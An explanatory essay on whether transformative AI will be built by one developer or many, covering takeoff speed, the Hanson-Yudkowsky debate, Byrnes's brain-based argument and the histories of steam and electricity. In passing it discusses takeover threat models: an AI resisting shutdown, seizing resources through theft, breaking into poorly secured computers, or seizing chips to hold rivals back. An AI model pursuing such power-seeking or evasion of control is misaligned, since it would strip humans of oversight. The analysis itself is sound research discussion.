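# Concentrated and distributed development of transformative AI, and what each means for alignment

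## What concentrated and distributed development mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *concentrated development*, one developer, or very few, builds it well before anyone else. In *distributed development*, many developers contribute to it and none is far ahead of the others. Researchers disagree about which is more likely and which would be safer.

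*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers, users or humanity intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so. A mild case is a chatbot that flatters people who want honest advice; a grave one would be a very capable system that works to stop anyone from switching it off. If one developer has a system that nobody else can match, the outcome depends heavily on whether that developer got alignment right, and outsiders may have no system strong enough to check it with. If a hundred developers have comparable systems, a single mistake is less likely to settle the outcome, but more developers are in a position to make one.

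Richard Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) compares three very different threats: a misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas, one that a company serves to a million people, and one that runs throughout a major military. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work.) Ngo says that people who worry mostly about small actors, such as terrorist groups, see the danger in decentralizing AI, while people who worry mostly about large actors see it in centralizing AI.

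### Transformative AI, general-purpose technologies and AI models

The comparison with the industrial revolution goes back to Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition, which *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) discusses alongside several later ones. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone prefer "transformative" to "human-level" because an AI system could upend society without matching people at everything. A system that only designed drugs and materials, but did so far better than any laboratory, might qualify. The standard is still high. Electricity and the internal combustion engine changed daily life, but they judge that neither alone altered civilization as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The standard is also vague, and they complain that nobody has made clear what a comparable change would consist of.

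Electricity is what economists call a general-purpose technology. These technologies spread to most sectors of the economy, keep improving for decades, and make it easier to invent other things. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, illustrate all three traits with the electric motor. Electric motors accounted for less than 5 percent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and over 80 percent by 1930. Over the same decades, electric power got steadily cheaper and the motors more efficient. The motors also led to new factory designs. Steam-powered plants carried power through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Small electric motors let owners put each machine where the work needed it, and redesigning factories this way raised productivity well beyond the savings on energy.

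Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in a later paper also called *General Purpose Technologies*, caution that most technologies have each of these marks to some degree, so the class has no sharp boundary. In their data, electricity spread more widely than information technology, while information technology improved faster and prompted more inventions. Some technologies with enormous effects fall outside the class. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations without having many uses. None of the marks concerns who developed the technology. A technology can become widely used whether one firm developed it or a thousand did, so wide use is poor evidence of how concentrated its development was.

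An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, or weights, which the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model performs well. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation this takes. Few organizations can afford enough of it to train a *frontier model*, which is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people send requests to the model through a chat window or an API (a connection for other software).

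### One spectrum or three

Much of the older debate was about whether *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would be fast or slow. In 2024 Ngo proposed a different scale, which Matthew Barnett (2024) quotes in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*. The scale ranges from a concentrated takeoff, "within one organization in one country", to a distributed takeoff "involving many organizations and countries".

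Even this scale combines two counts, the number of organizations developing transformative AI and the number of countries they are in. If five rival companies in one country are developing it, development is distributed by organization but concentrated by country. Which count matters will depend on whether that country's government intervenes.

Barnett agrees that the scale captures something important but objects that people use "concentration" for three different things. The first is the development of AI, or how far a small number of organizations produce the most advanced models. The second is the provision of AI as a service, or who runs the models on servers and offers access to them. The third is control, by which Barnett means the practical power to decide what AI systems do, including which tasks they perform and how they are fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose).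 Control would be as concentrated as possible if one president commanded every major system. It would be highly dispersed if billions of users each directed AI to their own ends, or if billions of AI agents each pursued their own separate ends.

Development, provision and control can each be concentrated while the others are dispersed. A few developers might license their models to hundreds of hosting companies, which leaves development concentrated and provision dispersed. A few hosts might run all the models but let customers fine-tune them freely, which leaves provision concentrated and control much less so. Or dozens of firms might build excellent models, and a government at war might then take control of all of them, which leaves development dispersed and control concentrated. Two people can therefore both be right when one calls AI highly concentrated, thinking of the few leading firms,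 and the other calls it highly decentralized, thinking of the users. The number of AI systems that share the capability is a separate question. A single company could run thousands of narrow agents that have general ability only as a group, an arrangement some researchers call patchwork AGI.

A reader of Barnett's post on the forum LessWrong objected that the three dimensions form a chain, because whoever holds the model or the hardware can cut everyone else off. The reader expected that to happen during a takeoff. Barnett answered that Amazon has the final say over its cloud servers but gives customers wide freedom over what they run, because it depends on their payments. Contracts and law could make that freedom more secure, much as bank customers keep control of accounts that the bank hosts. Barnett granted that observers could misjudge who was in charge, and that a government able to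 nationalize AI might turn out to have held real control all along.

The reply works in ordinary times. Amazon needs its customers partly because it could not make better use of all those servers itself. But a developer whose AI could do enormously valuable research in-house might come to value the computing time its customers use more than the money they pay for it. So it helps to divide control further, into the everyday direction of AI systems and the final say when interests conflict. A billion people can direct AI day to day while a handful of firms, or one government, keeps the final say.

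In 2024, Barnett judged that development was becoming concentrated and, on somewhat weaker evidence, that provision was consolidating. Barnett also judged that control remained diffuse, and that this makes a single, unified misaligned agent less likely.

### Speed, smoothness and outcome

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an earlier catalogue by Barnett, records that the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A takeoff can be fast without being concentrated, even though speed gives rivals less time to catch up. The economist Robin Hanson argues that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, yet he expects no project, or small set of projects, to outstrip everyone else. He treats AI as an input to the whole economy, somewhat like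 electricity. A takeoff could also be slow and concentrated, for example if a state monopoly without serious rivals took thirty years to make the same progress.

Smoothness is separate from speed, but the term "slow takeoff" confuses the two. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. That means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown, followed later by growth of 100 percent. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the term and tentatively predicts that a smooth takeoff will take less calendar time on average than an abrupt one. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares smooth progress to the face of Mount Everest,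 which is very steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimeter away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

Smooth progress probably lets more developers compete, because followers have smaller gaps to close. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats a slow, continuous takeoff as likely to involve more actors for much the same reason. But smooth progress can still leave only one developer if each small step costs more than the one before, and a large step can spread quickly to other developers if its inventor publishes it.

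A further question is who ends up with power. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a superiority large enough for its holder to dominate the rest of the world. A developer could be years ahead and still lack this advantage. Its own government might take over the project, its lead might be in tasks with little military value, or its rivals might have nuclear weapons that still deter it.

The table shows how four writers combine these features. It draws on the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* and on Barnett's catalogue. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an early theorist of AI risk, and Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster. An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI.

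| Whose view | Pace of change | Does one project suddenly jump far ahead? | Can one project gain a decisive strategic advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Intelligence explosion, with little warning | Yes | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion, after large visible changes | No | Yes |
| Christiano | Intelligence explosion, after large visible changes | No | No |
| Hanson | Economy might double within months | No | No |

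Yudkowsky and Hanson both expect very rapid change but disagree about everything to do with concentration. Kokotajlo's row is the least familiar combination, and it represents only one of several scenarios Kokotajlo has in mind. In this scenario, a project gets massively ahead without any sudden jump, perhaps by investing far more than its rivals or by turning a small lead into a large one. A note on the wiki page calls this situation unstable, since a project that dominant could probably produce the jump soon afterwards.

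### How to measure concentration

The simplest measure of concentrated development is the number of developers that have a frontier model. This ignores differences in their size, so Barnett suggests looking at the leading developers' shares of computing resources, revenue or research breakthroughs. Economists often combine shares into one figure by adding up their squares. One divided by that sum gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would be just as concentrated. The result is four if four developers each have a quarter of all training compute, but about 1.4 if their shares are 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent. The second case is much closer to a monopoly than a count of four developers suggests.

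Compute measures effort, however, and effort doesn't always produce capability. A more direct measure is the *lead*, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. How far ahead a given lead puts a developer depends on the pace of progress. If capability on some scale doubles every year, a developer with a three-month lead is 19 percent ahead. If it doubles every month, the same lead puts the developer ahead by a factor of eight. This is one way the speed of progress can affect concentration, though the two are separate questions.

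*Lumpiness* is the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. Katja Grace, who studies the history of technological progress, measures a step by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. If a measure of performance has doubled every year and one new system multiplies it by 32, that step equals five years of progress. A developer who takes such a step and keeps the method secret is far ahead for a while. In a field where no step equals more than a few months of progress, a long lead has to come from something else, such as money. Grace's method requires judging how to extend the past trend. For example, someone in 1800 who extended the previous century's progress would have badly underestimated the next century's.

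### Hard cases

Suppose a billion people use one company's AI. This doesn't show whether development is concentrated, because three rivals may have models that are just as good but have fewer customers. Provision is concentrated if the company hosts the model itself and has most of the market. The large number of users shows only that everyday control is decentralized, since each user decides what to ask for. The company still has the final say, because it can retrain the model and so change what all of them get.

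In a second case, three companies constantly train their models on one another's outputs, a technique called distillation, and stay within weeks of each other. Judged by the number of companies and the size of the lead, development among them is evenly matched. But the closeness may depend on the copying. If two of the companies mostly imitate the third, and the third stops offering its best model to the public, a gap of weeks could grow to a year or more. The time the followers would need to catch up without copying would be more informative, but nobody can observe it directly while the copying continues. The three models are also not independent attempts at alignment, because a model trained on another's answers can pick up its faults along with its skills.

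The hardest case for the definitions is a leading developer that releases the weights of its best model. Provision and control spread almost at once, at least among people with hardware good enough to run the model, but development may not change much. Under a literal reading of the definition, the lead falls to zero, because every follower now has the leader's present capability. Yet those followers may lack the methods and training compute to make the next model, so it makes more sense to measure the lead by what they could build themselves. By that measure, a developer that was two years ahead is still ahead after the release, though by somewhat less, because its rivals can study the weights and build on them. The developer loses the final say over the released model, since it cannot recall the copies or stop their owners from modifying them. It keeps the final say over its next model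 for as long as it withholds the weights.

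## The argument that one team could make a sudden breakthrough

A developer can build up a lead slowly, by outspending its rivals, or get one all at once, by discovering something they don't know. The classic story of concentrated development is about sudden discovery. A few programmers work out how to build a far better kind of AI, and within weeks they, or the AI itself, are more powerful than everyone else put together. Five things have to be true for this to happen:

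1. There is a very large improvement in AI that nobody has found yet.
2. A small team finds it before any large developer does.
3. The improvement works without vast amounts of computing power, data or money.
4. Rivals can't copy it, or find it for themselves, until it is too late.
5. The resulting system becomes better than the rest of the world combined at innovating or at taking resources from others.

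Any of these can fail while the others hold. A small team might find an enormous improvement but need a billion-dollar data center to use it, and would then probably end up working for a company that has one. Or the improvement might run on a laptop, but a hundred other teams might be using it a month later.

Robin Hanson, an economist who expects no project to outstrip the rest, gave the most exact account of what a sudden breakthrough by one team would require. In the "local explosion" he described in 2017, a team and its AI start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, meaning a single design change with large consequences, and the improved system helps the team find several more innovations quickly. (Hanson also allows for a threshold, a size beyond which a system's abilities grow out of all proportion.) Other AI teams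 improve much less in the meantime. The system becomes better than the whole rest of the world, other AIs included, at one or more key tasks. The task might be theft, which includes stopping others from stealing back, or innovation, in the sense of making itself better at a wide range of mental work. Its resources then grow until it has in effect taken over the world, all within hours to months.

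Hanson states the claim so exactly because people often believe a weaker one and think it is enough to support the argument. Machines could soon become much smarter than humans, and the world economy could grow many times faster than it does now, without any one team getting far ahead. Hanson's closest comparison is the first team to build an atomic bomb, if that team had also been able to conquer the world with it.

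### The debate of 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts, mostly from late 2008, in which the two argued about whether one team could make a sudden breakthrough. "Foom" is their word for an AI's very rapid growth in ability.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help make better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can undercut most industries at once. Hanson asked what would give such a plan even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart saw by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and his team went on to do it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse seen in public, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. But it never became radically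 productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have made much difference. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, and their lineages split only a few million years ago. Natural selection kept working at roughly its usual rate, and human brains ended up about three times as large as those of a typical primate our size, with some changes in organization. Yet humans can build nuclear reactors, which no number of chimpanzees could do. Yudkowsky guessed that one improvement led to another. Modeling other minds may have helped our ancestors model their own, which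 helped with language, which led to politics, which rewarded wit. He admitted that nobody can tell the actual order from fossils. For AI, this suggests that a small difference in design can produce an enormous difference in ability, and that a similar system may never catch up.

Yudkowsky added an example from physics. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor out of layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction could sustain itself only if *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused, was at least 1. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach this point between layers 56 and 57. It then ran at a *k* of 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. Steady work can therefore produce nothing dramatic until it crosses a threshold and sets off a runaway reaction. Yudkowsky suspected that AI capable of improving AI has a similar threshold.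 He also thought that a human programmer with a deep enough insight into intelligence could jump ahead of others, much as Newton's calculus opened up a huge set of problems at once.

Hanson's reply identified a weakness in the comparison with chimpanzees, which couldn't acquire the human improvements because useful genes rarely cross from one species to another. Among humans, innovations have also spread by imitation and communication, which limited how much the first people to have them could gain. Hanson thought this was why farming and industry left the winners much less dominant than the first successful form of life had been. An AI company whose rival has a better design can learn about it by hiring the rival's staff. Another problem with the analogy is that natural selection never rewarded the ability to do science as such, so an easy route to it could go unused for millions of years,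 whereas AI companies are constantly looking for easy routes.

Yudkowsky responded to the point about copying by noting that the AI programs of 2008 shared almost nothing they had learned. A new project could get raw data from elsewhere, but not concepts that another program had already worked out. Even two copies of the same program, shown their first apple, would each form their own concept of it and would need a common language to exchange what they had learned. This would be harder still for programs with different designs, so each AI's improvements would mostly stay with it.

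Hanson thought this described a young field. New technologies vary widely at first and then settle on a standard form, after which competitors share a great deal and work on small variations. He divided an AI system into its architecture, the few features on which everything else depends, and its content, the many small parts that developers can add separately. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share an architecture, the whole industry may grow very fast, but it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead. In a later post (2010), he compared minds with cities. Land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people want to be near the other people there. Yet a city works well because people have got many details right, and nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and build one that makes all others obsolete.

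By the end of the debate, Hanson suspected that the whole dispute came down to how powerful architecture is and how quickly anyone can find insights into it, which seems right. Ten successive insights that each doubled a system's performance would multiply it by about a thousand. If one team found all ten in a month, other teams wouldn't have time to catch up, whereas over a decade most of the field would pick up the insights through conferences and job changes.

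In Yudkowsky's argument, the team could start with little hardware. An AI that was improving itself slowly might rent far more computers, or break into badly defended ones over the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it improve only ten times faster, that would still be a large speedup. He wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years rather than weeks. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might then have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

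### A brain in a box, or smooth expansion

Few people developed the argument further in writing. In 2017 Hanson complained that the scenario was still the main reason for society to worry about AI, yet almost nobody was evaluating how likely it was. Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar remark in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He contrasted two pictures of how advanced AI might arrive. In the "brain in a box" picture, AI remains fairly limited until someone suddenly has a single system with roughly the full range of human abilities, in a world that otherwise looks much as it did before. In the smooth expansion picture, AI systems take on more and more tasks and get better at each, so nobody can say which day human-level AI arrived. Rivals see each partial success and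 can imitate it.

In an interview, Garfinkel put the chance of a very large jump at under 10 percent. He explains in *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode* that he recorded the interview about a year before it was published, when language models could do very little.

His estimate covers only the chance of a jump. The argument also requires that a small team get the jump, be able to use it, and keep it. Someone who gives each of the five premises a 63 percent chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, should give all five together about 10 percent. This arithmetic is slightly unfair to Yudkowsky, who offered many reasons to expect a jump in AI progress and didn't need all of them to be right. Having several reasons makes a jump more likely, but it doesn't make the jump harder for other teams to copy.

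### A cheap method modeled on the brain

By 2025 most researchers working on AI risk expected large language models to improve fairly steadily until they surpassed humans, and many thought the idea of a sudden breakthrough had been refuted. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that works like the brain, tried to revive it. He expects language models to stall before they lead to superintelligence (AI that works things out far better and faster than people in nearly every domain), and he grants that his view depends on this.

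Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he takes it to be more or less one learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The instructions for building this algorithm fit into some 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. Yet this one brain design, without modification, was enough for people to develop farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple and extremely powerful way of learning exists. He argues that nobody has found it yet, because a correct theory of the cortex would let someone write a program that does what the cortex does, and existing simulations are unimpressive.

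Byrnes also expects this method to need little computation and little further research. He guesses that something like one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level system from scratch, with less than a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, which trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his figure is at most about 2 × 10²². Once the method did anything clearly relevant to human-level AI, he expects that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work would take it to superintelligence. He reads the forecast *AI 2027* as putting the same step at millions of person-years. He expects the step to take at most two years, and possibly no time at all, even without AI systems helping with the research.

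Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes little extra work. Language models, by contrast, get most of their ability from imitating human text. He thinks this makes them useful quickly but then keeps them near what humans already know.

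The method's low cost would let a small team get there first, but Byrnes also expects that tens of thousands of groups and individuals could train such a system once they knew how. He says the people most likely to find the method are researchers who publish their toy models and code. The leader's advantage then depends almost entirely on how quickly the method leads to superintelligence. If that takes three months, a rival three months behind is only starting when the leader finishes. Byrnes adds that the first superintelligence could seize chips and hold others back. If it takes two years, though, it is much less clear why the leader would remain alone.

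### Would someone have found it already?

One objection is that someone should have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely go undiscovered for years and then suddenly appear, but he names a few that did, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, as evidence that a large reward doesn't guarantee quick success.

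Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain everyday research aids, like search engines and programming software, and would not discover the new method on their own. That prediction looks weaker now that AI does a growing share of the leading developers' research. If large companies' models find the new method, the discovery will belong to those companies rather than to a small team.

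Readers of Byrnes's essay offered better arguments on both sides. One suggested why nobody might have found the method yet. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. That much computation cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, and the reader expected it to cost about $30,000 in 2030. Researchers have therefore only recently become able to run many experiments at the scale of a brain. Even so, on these grounds alone, the reader would put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at no more than about 25 percent. The explanation also fits poorly with Byrnes's own estimate of 2 × 10²² operations, which would cost about $13,000 at the 2025 price. If the method needs that little computation, researchers have been able to afford it for longer, and it is harder to explain why none of them has found it.

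According to another reply, the objection is much stronger if one considers that someone will presumably first have an incomplete version of the method, less efficient but already useful for something. Large developers could notice it, pay for it and combine it with their language models. Byrnes answers that hardly anyone will care about the new method until it does things that language models can't, and that reaching that point takes most of the work. He argues that anything that could stop the method short of superintelligence would also have stopped it short of being useful. Smooth progress would require some obstacle to slow the method down between those two points, and he can't see what it would be.

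Memory is one possible bottleneck. A reader noted that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each corresponds to one parameter stored in one byte, a comparable system needs 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming chip holds. The reader admitted that treating a connection as a parameter is very rough. But if it is even nearly right, a small version of the method could be useful long before anyone could afford a large one, and the companies with the most hardware would have the advantage.

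Other readers doubted that the cortex does anything so different. One, who had worked on models of a deeper part of the brain, thought that the cortex and the transformer (the design behind today's language models) do roughly the same kind of thing. On that view, language models lack something found elsewhere in the brain, and the next advance will be an addition to them. Another reader observed that several alternative designs have matched the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that those designs may share a limitation. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the cortex as Byrnes's only evidence that something much better exists.

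### How the forecasts have fared

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky both made claims specific enough to check. Yudkowsky was right that AI had enormous room to improve and that machines would have to learn most of what they know. Hanson had defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. He said it was "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the moon. Language models are much closer to the approach Hanson dismissed than to Cyc.

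But Yudkowsky misjudged where the improvement would come from. He expected it to come from deep insight into how intelligence works. When someone asked whether he was using neural networks, he answered, "I think emphatically not". One plan he ridiculed was to buy a huge supercomputer and run the most advanced neural networks on it. Developers did roughly that, training the networks on a great deal of text, and they still understand the results poorly. The use of so much text supports Hanson, who had told Yudkowsky that AI would need to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows.

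The evidence so far is against the idea that a small team can manage without vast resources. Small groups have had important ideas, but large companies turned those ideas into the most capable models. Training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than a few programmers could pay for.

Hanson was closer to right about copying. Most developers settled on variations of one architecture, as he predicted. Yudkowsky was right in a narrow sense, since developers still don't lift a concept out of one model and insert it into another of a different design. But he thought AIs would need a special language to share what they had learned, and ordinary language turned out to work well enough. Distillation passes on many of a model's skills this way. Leakage isn't inevitable, though. The AI researcher François Chollet blames OpenAI for ending open publication at the frontier, and a company that publishes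 nothing is a little more like UberTool.

Yudkowsky also argued against a future of many narrow AIs that match humans only as a group. He took this to be Hanson's view, but said he might have misunderstood it. He thought an AI that could do biology research as humans do it could also learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can also make other things. The leading models are general, which supports him, but their generality is little evidence of how many developers will have such a model.

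No system has come close to outperforming the rest of the world. Yudkowsky listed some things that shouldn't happen if he was right, including that programmers would smoothly improve a system that mostly doesn't modify itself to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond. Language models have followed this path quite closely. Their developers have taken them past most people at many tasks, one release at a time, and no model has pulled far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky's best defense is that he expected the real acceleration to start when AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, and AI has only recently begun to do a large share of that work.

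Much of this record does not apply to Byrnes's version, which concerns a method that nobody has yet. But a small team that found the method now would face stronger competition than one with a comparable idea in 2008. Large companies already have enormous data centers, capable AI to help them analyze a rival's work, and strong reasons to buy or copy a better design, so the team would have to finish before these companies noticed.

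## Who developed steam power, electricity and computing

Hanson expects AI to spread through the economy somewhat as electricity did, without any project getting far ahead of the rest. Electricity, steam power and computing are the standard examples of general-purpose technologies, so their histories are a rough test of whether such technologies come from many developers. The people who made the core inventions were mostly different from those who improved, supplied and found uses for them. Invention and use were widely spread in all three cases, but supply often became concentrated, and a few times a single patent or company held others back for years.

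### Steam power

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built the first steam engine that could reliably drain a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down. Newcomen had to work under Thomas Savery's older patent, which covered raising water by fire in general and ran until 1733. The engine used a lot of coal because it heated and cooled the same cylinder on every stroke. This mattered little at coal mines but more at the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in the far southwest of England, which had to bring their coal by sea from Wales.

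Engineers rated engines by their "duty", the pounds of water an engine could lift one foot by burning a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) traces this figure over more than a century. John Smeaton made a small model engine, varied its parts one at a time, and in 1772 built a full-size engine with a duty of 9.45 million, almost double the best earlier result. James Watt improved the engine by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. His first pumping engines reached 18 million, and his mature design 26 million.

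Watt patented the separate condenser in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. He and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, provided drawings, supervision and a few important parts, and the customer bought most of the engine elsewhere. Their profit came from a yearly royalty equal to a third of what the customer saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. So even a legal monopoly on a much better engine left two-thirds of the savings with the user, who could go back to a Newcomen engine. Boulton and Watt put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801.

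The mine owners came to resent the royalties, and local engineers resented the patent even more. Boulton and Watt refused to license the condenser to others, and they obstructed Jonathan Hornblower's work on the compound engine he developed in 1781, which uses the same steam in two cylinders in succession. Some owners installed unlicensed engines anyway. After a long legal fight, Watt won a complete victory in 1799, a year before the patent expired.

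Nuvolari concludes that Watt's patent did serious harm to innovation, but *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) cites work by Selgin and Turner that takes a more favorable view of Watt. Cornish engineers took out two steam patents of their own between 1781 and 1800, and six between 1802 and 1810, which fits the idea that Watt was blocking them. But the end of the monopoly did little at first for the engines already in use. The mine owners were content to be free of the royalties and neglected their engines for about a decade.

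That changed in 1811, when a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the design and performance of every engine. They appointed Joel Lean, a respected colleague, to compile it, and *Lean's Engine Reporter* continued until 1904. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a pumping engine that combined Watt's condenser with high-pressure steam, and he let anyone copy it. Other engineers raised the pressure further, enlarged the boilers and reduced heat loss. Between about 1821 and 1844, average duty rose from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the duty of the best engines rose from 47 million to more than 100 million. The best Cornish engines were therefore almost four times as efficient as Watt's mature design, while Watt's gain over Smeaton was a little less than threefold. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on these engines in 1844, found it difficult to say who had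 made which improvement.

The economic historian Robert Allen calls this *collective invention*. Rival firms freely tell one another how their equipment works and how well it performs, and each makes small improvements to the shared design. Allen first described the practice among ironmakers in Cleveland, in northeast England. Between 1850 and 1875 they told competitors about the blast furnaces they had built, and the furnaces grew steadily taller and hotter and used less fuel.

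Cornwall suited this arrangement for several reasons. No theory could predict how well a new engine would run, so engineers had to learn from existing ones. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when any of them saved coal. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, which gave good engineers a reason to want their results published. Memories of Boulton and Watt also made people wary of monopolies. John Taylor, a leading mine entrepreneur, wrote in 1830 that the mine owners were "not the partisans of any individual engineer or engine maker". Cornish engineers took out only six steam patents in the four decades after 1811, three of them Trevithick's.

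It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from sharing, because the monthly reports and the high-pressure engine appeared within about a year of each other. New investment also mattered. Duty rose fastest while the copper mines were expanding, and it slowly declined after the 1850s even though the reports kept coming out. Still, the case shows that many competing engineers, none of them far ahead, could improve a technology well beyond where its most famous inventor left it.

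Many later uses of steam power came from people who knew a particular problem well. *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) traces steam railways to the wagonways on which men and horses hauled coal. Trevithick put an engine on rails, and George Stephenson, who had worked with stationary engines at a colliery, designed a locomotive in 1814. Others put engines in ships and cotton mills. Boulton and Watt lost all their Cornish business after 1800, though by then they were more interested in selling engines to factories.

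### Electricity

No single inventor played the role in electricity that Newcomen played in steam power. Michael Faraday built a primitive motor in 1821 and showed in 1831 that moving a magnet near a wire produces a current, but practical generators took another four decades. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan independently invented usable light bulbs in the late 1870s (BBC, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*).

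Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* lists the developments that followed. Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885. George Westinghouse introduced alternating current for lighting in 1886. Nikola Tesla developed a motor that ran on it in 1888, and Westinghouse was selling such motors by 1892.

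Edison's company was the first to sell electricity, but it lost its early lead in about a decade. Its stations produced direct current, which nobody could then send much more than a mile at a reasonable cost. Alternating current could travel much farther because transformers could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again at the other end. The large hydroelectric plant that opened at Niagara Falls in 1895 generated alternating current. By then, Edison's company had become part of General Electric through a merger.

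Electricity supply was also dispersed for a long time, because many factories generated their own power. Utilities had an advantage in using large steam engines, which were far more efficient. An engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower could burn as little as 1.5 pounds. Utilities could also run their generators for more of the day by powering lights at night and motors in the daytime, which is why Edison's company promoted motors.

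From 1907, American states began to give utilities regulated monopolies over whole territories. In 1917 the utilities' generating capacity and output overtook those of industrial plants. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that political changes let utilities largely escape regulation by town governments, and that investors funded holding companies, which ran regional networks centrally. Supply was now highly concentrated within each territory but much less so across the country. Utilities had little say over how customers used the power.

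### Why factories took about forty years to benefit

Around 1990, the economic historian Paul David used the history of the dynamo, or electric generator, to explain why computers seemed to be doing so little for productivity. Factories had been slow to gain from electricity as well. Devine's figures give the share of the power for driving machinery in American factories that came from each source:

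| Year | Electric motors | Steam | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 21% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 13% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 7% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 3% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 1% |

Electric motors first drove factory machinery in 1883 but took more than thirty years to provide half the power. Large productivity gains came later still. According to David and Wright, output in American manufacturing relative to labor and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

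Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept all the old shafts and belts, which saved little. Next they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. In 1893 a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for bids to bring in power from a nearby river. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske proposed large motors to turn the usual long shafts. S. B. Paine, a salesman for General Electric, proposed seventeen smaller motors on the ceiling, each driving a group of machines, which would take up no floor space and keep the air cleaner. The mill accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive. The largest productivity gains came from freedom of layout, which owners gained only in the last stage, when each machine got its own motor.

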